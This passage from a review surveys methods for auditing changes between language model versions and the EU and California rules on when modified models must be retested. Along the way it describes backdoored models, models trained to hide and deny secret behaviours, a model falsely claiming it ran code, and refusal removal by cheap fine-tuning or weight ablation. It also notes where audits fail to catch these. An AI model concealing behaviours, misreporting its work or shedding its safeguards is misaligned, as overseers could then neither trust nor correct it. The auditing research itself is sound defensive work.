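| MMD on sampled responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, but one costs far more than the other. All three methods had trouble with LoRA updates. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace returned log-probabilities.

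Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens of the output are almost exactly tied. They sample at a very low temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most likely token. Suppose an update raises one tied token's score by 0.01. At the ordinary temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

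As the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of a prompt whose most likely next tokens are tied provably grows without limit for almost any small change in the weights, while a prompt with one clear most likely token becomes useless for detecting such changes. A method that uses tied prompts matched the best tests that use log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as other tests that use only text.

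A test this sensitive can't show whether a change matters, because switching to different graphics processors and adding a backdoor can both alter a model's outputs slightly.

### Monitoring one behaviour

An auditor who cares about a particular behaviour can score each model's responses for that behaviour and ignore other changes. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each response a score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity, and compare the two models' score distributions. The auditor sets a tolerance ε, the largest difference that should not raise an alarm.

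This test is sequential, meaning that the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. Repeating an ordinary test would increase the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor ran an independent test every week, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

The sequential test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

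(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the scores of the reference model's response and the current model's response. φ is a small neural network trained on the scores from earlier prompts to tell the two models apart. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, φ(b) − φ(b′) averages at most ε. The numerator then averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the wealth does not grow on average. It follows that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, and the auditor reports a change if it does. If the models differ enough for the wealth to grow by 3% per prompt, this takes about 100 prompts.

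Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open chat models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Richter and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance by measuring a change that the auditor already accepts, such as the effect of different sampling settings. With that tolerance, the test detected increased toxicity in all five models they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. One of the five was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

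The test detects improvements as well as harm. In a translation audit, it flagged a much better translator in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts. A detected shift is therefore a reason to look at the scores to see whether the change is for better or worse.

The test cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same, however much data it uses. For example, a tuned model's toxicity score may not change if it politely explains how to make a weapon. The distribution also pools all prompts, so a model that became ruder to one group of users and more polite to another by the same amount could pass. Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed to detect backdoors, and that nobody yet has a reliable score for some important behaviours, such as deception.

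A test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a betting test to a simulated service that mixed another model's responses into 30% of its output. The test took about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. When only the sampling temperature differed, it raised an alarm within 200 queries in about 1% of runs.

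### Distance on a shared set of texts

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) measures distances between many models by representing each one as a vector of the log-probabilities it gives to the same 10,000 texts. Once each model's average is subtracted from its vector, the squared distance between two vectors, divided by the number of texts, is approximately twice the KL divergence between the models.

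Let d be the log of the ratio of the first model's probability for a text to the second model's. The average of e^d over texts sampled from the second model is exactly 1, because the first model's probabilities sum to one. For small d, e^d is about 1 + d + d²/2, so the average of d is about minus half the average of d². The KL divergence from the second model to the first is minus the average of d, so it is about half the average of d², or half the variance of d. The method estimates this variance on a fixed set of texts, which works if both models fit those texts well.

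Auditors can use the vectors to compare models with different architectures, because every language model assigns a probability to a whole text. The vectors also save computing time, because each model processes the texts only once, whereas comparing 1,018 models directly would mean about 518,000 pairs. Processing the texts takes about 10 minutes on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model.

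For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, a token-level form of the squared distance had a correlation of 0.893 with the KL divergence computed from full token probabilities. For pairs drawn from 287 models, the correlation was 0.904, but this was with a stand-in for KL because the exact value was too hard to compute.

The result depends on the texts, which came from the Pile, a large public collection used for training. A model could therefore change its answers to dangerous requests with little change in its vector. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* extends the method to pairs of prompts and responses, which lets an auditor choose prompts that matter for safety.

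In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used the same 10,000 texts to show what different KL divergence values mean in practice. They found consistent values with other random samples from the Pile but did not test other kinds of text.

| Models compared | Typical KL divergence (bits per byte of text) |
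|---|---|
| Same training, different random seed | 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after compression to 8 bits per weight | 0.44 |
| Before and after compression to 4 bits per weight | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models chosen at random | 2.2 |

The fine-tuning value adds up to about 270 nats over a text of average length, far beyond the range where Pinsker's inequality gives a meaningful bound. Compression, which developers use to make models cheaper to run, moved models about as far as fine-tuning did, so the two would be hard to separate with a threshold on this distance. The direction of movement might separate them better, because compression shifted models within a family in nearly the same direction.

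Kishino and colleagues also compared this distance with weight distance late in the pretraining of the Pythia models. When the number of steps increased tenfold, the squared weight distance also grew about tenfold, but the KL divergence grew only about 1.6-fold. Weight distance would therefore overstate how much the models' outputs were still changing.

An auditor who can see only the models' text can use the MMD as a distance between them. Gao and colleagues found that one provider's version of Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the official weights, about the same as that between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But across versions of the Llama models, the MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed.

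### Features found in only one model

Finding out what has changed is harder. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an auditing competition in which teams had to discover that a model was exploiting 52 hidden biases in its reward model. Some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

One approach is to compare the models' internal features. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, so that each feature has a counterpart in both. The training favours shared features, which is unhelpful for finding differences. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve some features for each model. A reserved feature can help reconstruct only its own model's activations.

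The researchers first tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. The researchers then compared two pairs of real models from different companies. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers tested promising features by strengthening or weakening them while the model being studied generated text.

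The researchers found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The same intervention in Llama had almost no effect. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature.

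Most features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken write that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates and call the method "not a silver bullet". Across five training runs of the crosscoder, they found the Communist Party feature every time and the American feature four times. For audits of a tuned model, the main drawback is that the method had trouble in preliminary trials comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version.

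### Amplifying the difference in outputs

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a simpler method, which exaggerates what training changed. At each token, it takes the logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) from before and after training and computes

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

The auditor then samples from the amplified scores. This multiplies each token's new probability by (new/old)^α and rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, α = 0.3 roughly doubles the new probability of a token that training made ten times more likely, and a response with eight such tokens becomes about 256 times more likely.

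Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested this on three small or medium-sized models.

| Case | Rate with ordinary sampling | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to a question about a marriage, after training on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
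| A backdoored model's hostile phrase, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the reinforcement learning case, the finished model complied one time in 100, so amplification gave early warning of a real change. The best value of α varies with the size of the change, and the researchers used 0.3, 20 and 1 in the three cases.

The amplified rates overstate how often a behaviour occurs, so an auditor needs the rare-event sampling methods described earlier to estimate the true rate. The backdoor result also relied on an imperfect backdoor. Its training was supposed to prevent the phrase from appearing without the trigger, but left a small trace that amplification could enlarge. This method could not detect a backdoor that left no trace on ordinary prompts.

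### Directions in the weight change

An auditor with both sets of weights can examine the difference between them directly. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 updates, ordered by strength. Each update maps one input direction to one output direction. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest output directions from two matrices in each layer and monitors the model's activations along them. With 20 directions per matrix, a 32-layer model would have 1,280 directions to monitor. In principle, this could catch a backdoor the first time someone uses the trigger, because the trigger has to act through the changed weights.

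*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction in each weight change, to isolate the behaviour that training added. The paper tests this method on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. The method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but it barely improved on the baseline for models trained on example conversations. Amplifying output differences worked about as well, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference.

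These directions seem less useful for sorting harmful updates from harmless ones. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), a detector adapted from *Watch the Weights* had an AUC between 0.57 and 0.66 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for backdoors. The paper's own method, TRACE, at first scored 0.23 on backdoors, meaning it usually ranked the backdoored models as safer. Adding a reference built from 24 known backdoor training runs for each base model raised its score to 0.72.

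Researchers can also use known examples to construct a harmful direction in weight space. They fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of a harmful trait and another on examples of its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. To compare a new weight change with this direction, they compute the cosine of the angle between them. In one set of experiments, the cosine separated updates that caused emergent misalignment from control updates, with a few exceptions. The method did not require finding a prompt that produced a misaligned answer.

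The cosine between an update and a harmful direction falls when harmful training is only a small part of the update. A change of length 1 along the harmful direction has a cosine of 1 by itself, but about 0.1 when combined with an unrelated change of length 10. A broad round of training could therefore hide a harmful component that would be obvious after narrow training.

Adding random noise to the weights has not worked well for detecting misalignment. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, thought that a model engaged in hidden strategic reasoning might be unusually fragile. It measured how much random weight change was needed to shift a model's outputs by a fixed KL divergence. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, the misaligned models were slightly less fragile than the aligned ones, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Large random changes to the activations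 did make the misaligned models diverge more than the aligned ones. In a second test, on unusual inputs, two versions of the weight-noise method had AUCs of 0.38 and 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based method. EleutherAI currently has no plans to continue this work.

### Agents that question both models

A language model can also do the auditing. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers built an agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models, and reports the differences it can confirm. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five responses at a time from each model. The researchers instruct it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

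The agent found real differences between versions of Google's Gemini models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused. When the agent compared a model with itself, it seldom reported a difference.

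The researchers next gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to short prompts. Across 50 runs per case, the agent was better at identifying the behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered it. For subtler changes, such as a different indentation style in code, it nearly always did better than an agent that could see only one model.

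The agent failed on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to secretly assume that the user is a woman. It reported several differences from the original model, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the speaker was an AI, but not the secret assumption. The researchers checked some of these differences, and those seemed true. They attribute the failure to the test model, whose training had caused many side effects that were easier to notice. That is a fair criticism of the test, but ordinary updates also change many things at once, so an auditor has to be able to find a dangerous change among others.

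Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved text-based method, in which a language model describes the differences between two models, performed about as well as one that uses sparse autoencoders to examine the models' internals. The text-based method's descriptions were usually more abstract.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

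Researchers test audit methods on models with planted secrets so they can count how many the methods miss, but planting a secret can make it unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The average difference in activations between each model and its base, even on unrelated text, was enough for an agent to identify what the model had been trained to do. This agent did much better than agents that could only question the models. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because realistic training uses varied data with many objectives and would leave weaker, more scattered traces. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of test models.

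The training method also affects how hard a model is to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and that better training against confession made auditing harder. A detection rate from one kind of test model may therefore not apply to another, even when the hidden behaviour is the same.

Test models may be harder to audit than real ones in one respect. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviour, whereas a flaw that arises by accident may be easy to see once someone asks the right question. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies its method to two accidental flaws, Gemma 3's tendency to express distress in long conversations and a Qwen model's habit of claiming to have run code when it could not. The method fine-tunes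 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. Training too many parameters removes this difference between models. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B.

Natural cases like these are a more realistic test. But nobody has a complete list of what training changed in a real model, so researchers can check the differences a tool reports but can't count the ones it missed.

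## Rules on when a modified model must be tested again

Regulators and AI companies also have to decide how much a model can change before it needs new safety tests. The main rules in the European Union and California use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model) or general phrases such as "substantially modified". None of them uses KL divergence, weight distance or any of the other measures compared so far.

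### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, so the European Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

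A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and evaluate the model. For other models, the modifier's documentation only has to cover the modification.

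The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

For large language models of the standard design, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters (an invented figure) and took 10²⁵ operations to train, so it was trained on about 8.3 trillion tokens. The threshold for a modifier is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.8 trillion tokens. The table compares three possible modifications with this threshold.

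| Modification | Training tokens | Operations | Increase needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on a large body of specialist text | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 28 times |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens | 5 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 560,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples of 500 tokens, five passes | 250,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 11 million times |

The modification in the last row is about the size of the fine-tuning attacks that removed chat models' safeguards. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule effectively depends on whether the modifier used a third as much text as the original developer.

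The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, the same change could reach it in a large model but not in a small one.

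Developers often keep their compute figures secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original carries systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. This can make the rule much stricter. For an original that took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵ for a modifier who knows the figure and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one who doesn't.

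The Commission gives no rule for a chain of modifications. If five companies modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original training compute, the added compute equals the original, but no company has passed the one-third threshold. Compute is easy to add up along such a chain, unlike reverse KL, but someone would have to record how much each company used.

The one-third rule also doesn't apply to a developer that modifies its own model. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It expects developers of models with systemic risk to assess those models continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It doesn't set an amount of further training that by itself requires a new assessment.

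### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail for models with systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary, but according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, there is a strong incentive to sign because regulators will treat adherence as evidence of compliance with the act.

Under the Code, a developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that the earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training after pretraining can be such a reason. So can new tools or more computing power per answer, even though neither changes the weights. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

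A developer can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. It can then skip the evaluation by independent outsiders that the Code otherwise expects, and it doesn't have to update its report every six months. The developer judges similarity separately for each systemic risk, on three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
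- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The reference model must have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and have no other reason to doubt its safety. These conditions address the first premise of the argument that small changes are safe, which is that the reference model is acceptable, although for older models a release date can replace an assessment.

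The benchmark condition measures behavioural distance in only one direction, so a model that has become worse at biology passes however much its outputs have changed. A model that has lost its refusals could also pass, because its score on a test of dangerous knowledge may stay the same. Only the condition about known differences would catch that model, and only if the developer had looked for the change. Running a short set of refusal tests on both models would fix much of this problem with little extra work, but it would still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

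### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must disclose a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that this risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The law does not prescribe a particular test.

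SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer in effect writes its own definition. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but not a framework, so outsiders may never learn how they decide.

An earlier Californian law on the disclosure of training data defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 doesn't adopt this definition, and the word "materially" would still leave open how large a change has to be.

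The law also covers fewer companies that modify models than the EU's rule does. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if it itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

### What companies use as a trigger

Some developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, describes these as guidelines that include how and when a company will test for dangerous capabilities. The early ones relied on compute and elapsed time:

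| Framework | Increase in effective compute that called for new tests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and other improvements |

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a training run that is twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. The rules also had time limits because fine-tuning can improve a model while adding very little compute. None of these triggers would have required a new test if the model had been fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples the day after an assessment.

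All three companies have since revised their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its compute multiple with general descriptions, such as an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights. However, the company has to test an update to find out whether it produced an unexpected gain. Light tests on every update could trigger full ones. The Code of Practice similarly asks its signatories to set points for lighter tests between full assessments, defined for example by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access.

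Capability scores are another possible trigger for retesting. In its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a version of the index described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Evaluators can estimate the index from any subset of the benchmarks, which makes it practical for frequent checks. But it measures general ability, which can stay almost the same when fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, as in the Llama 2 experiment described earlier.

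### Compute as a stand-in for distance

The best argument for compute is that regulators can use it before the modified model exists. A company has to reserve the hardware in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. Calculating this number doesn't require access to the weights, prompts or agreement about which behaviours matter. The measures in the earlier sections all need a finished model, and most also need a choice of inputs. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but keeps this measure, which it considers the most suitable option at present.

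IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a December 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in SB 53. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, warned that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June.

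On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, examined a related measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He looked at pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

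Kaplan was discussing when companies should slow down, not when they should retest a modified model, but the figures show that two models can look the same at the end of pretraining and differ greatly in ability after reinforcement learning. The figures don't include the compute used for reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether a one-third rule would have caught the difference.

Better algorithms also weaken a relative threshold over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that puts many benchmarks on one scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year for recent models, including improvements made after pretraining. Even at sixfold a year, methods would be 36 times as efficient after two years, so a company modifying a two-year-old model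 could do the equivalent of the model's entire original training with 2.8% of the original compute, far below one third. This calculation is rough because the estimates are for training new models, and modifications may not become more efficient at the same rate.

The counting rules also leave a gap when a modifier trains a model to imitate a stronger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier doesn't have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. It does have to count the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is publicly accessible, but this may be small by comparison.

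The objection is more basic for lost safeguards, because a developer can spend the same compute on teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests or on teaching it to comply. Little compute doesn't even guarantee a small weight distance, since a higher learning rate makes each training step larger without using more compute. Someone can also destroy a model's refusals without any training, by setting selected weights to zero or removing a single direction from them. Finding those weights takes some computation, but the training compute is zero.
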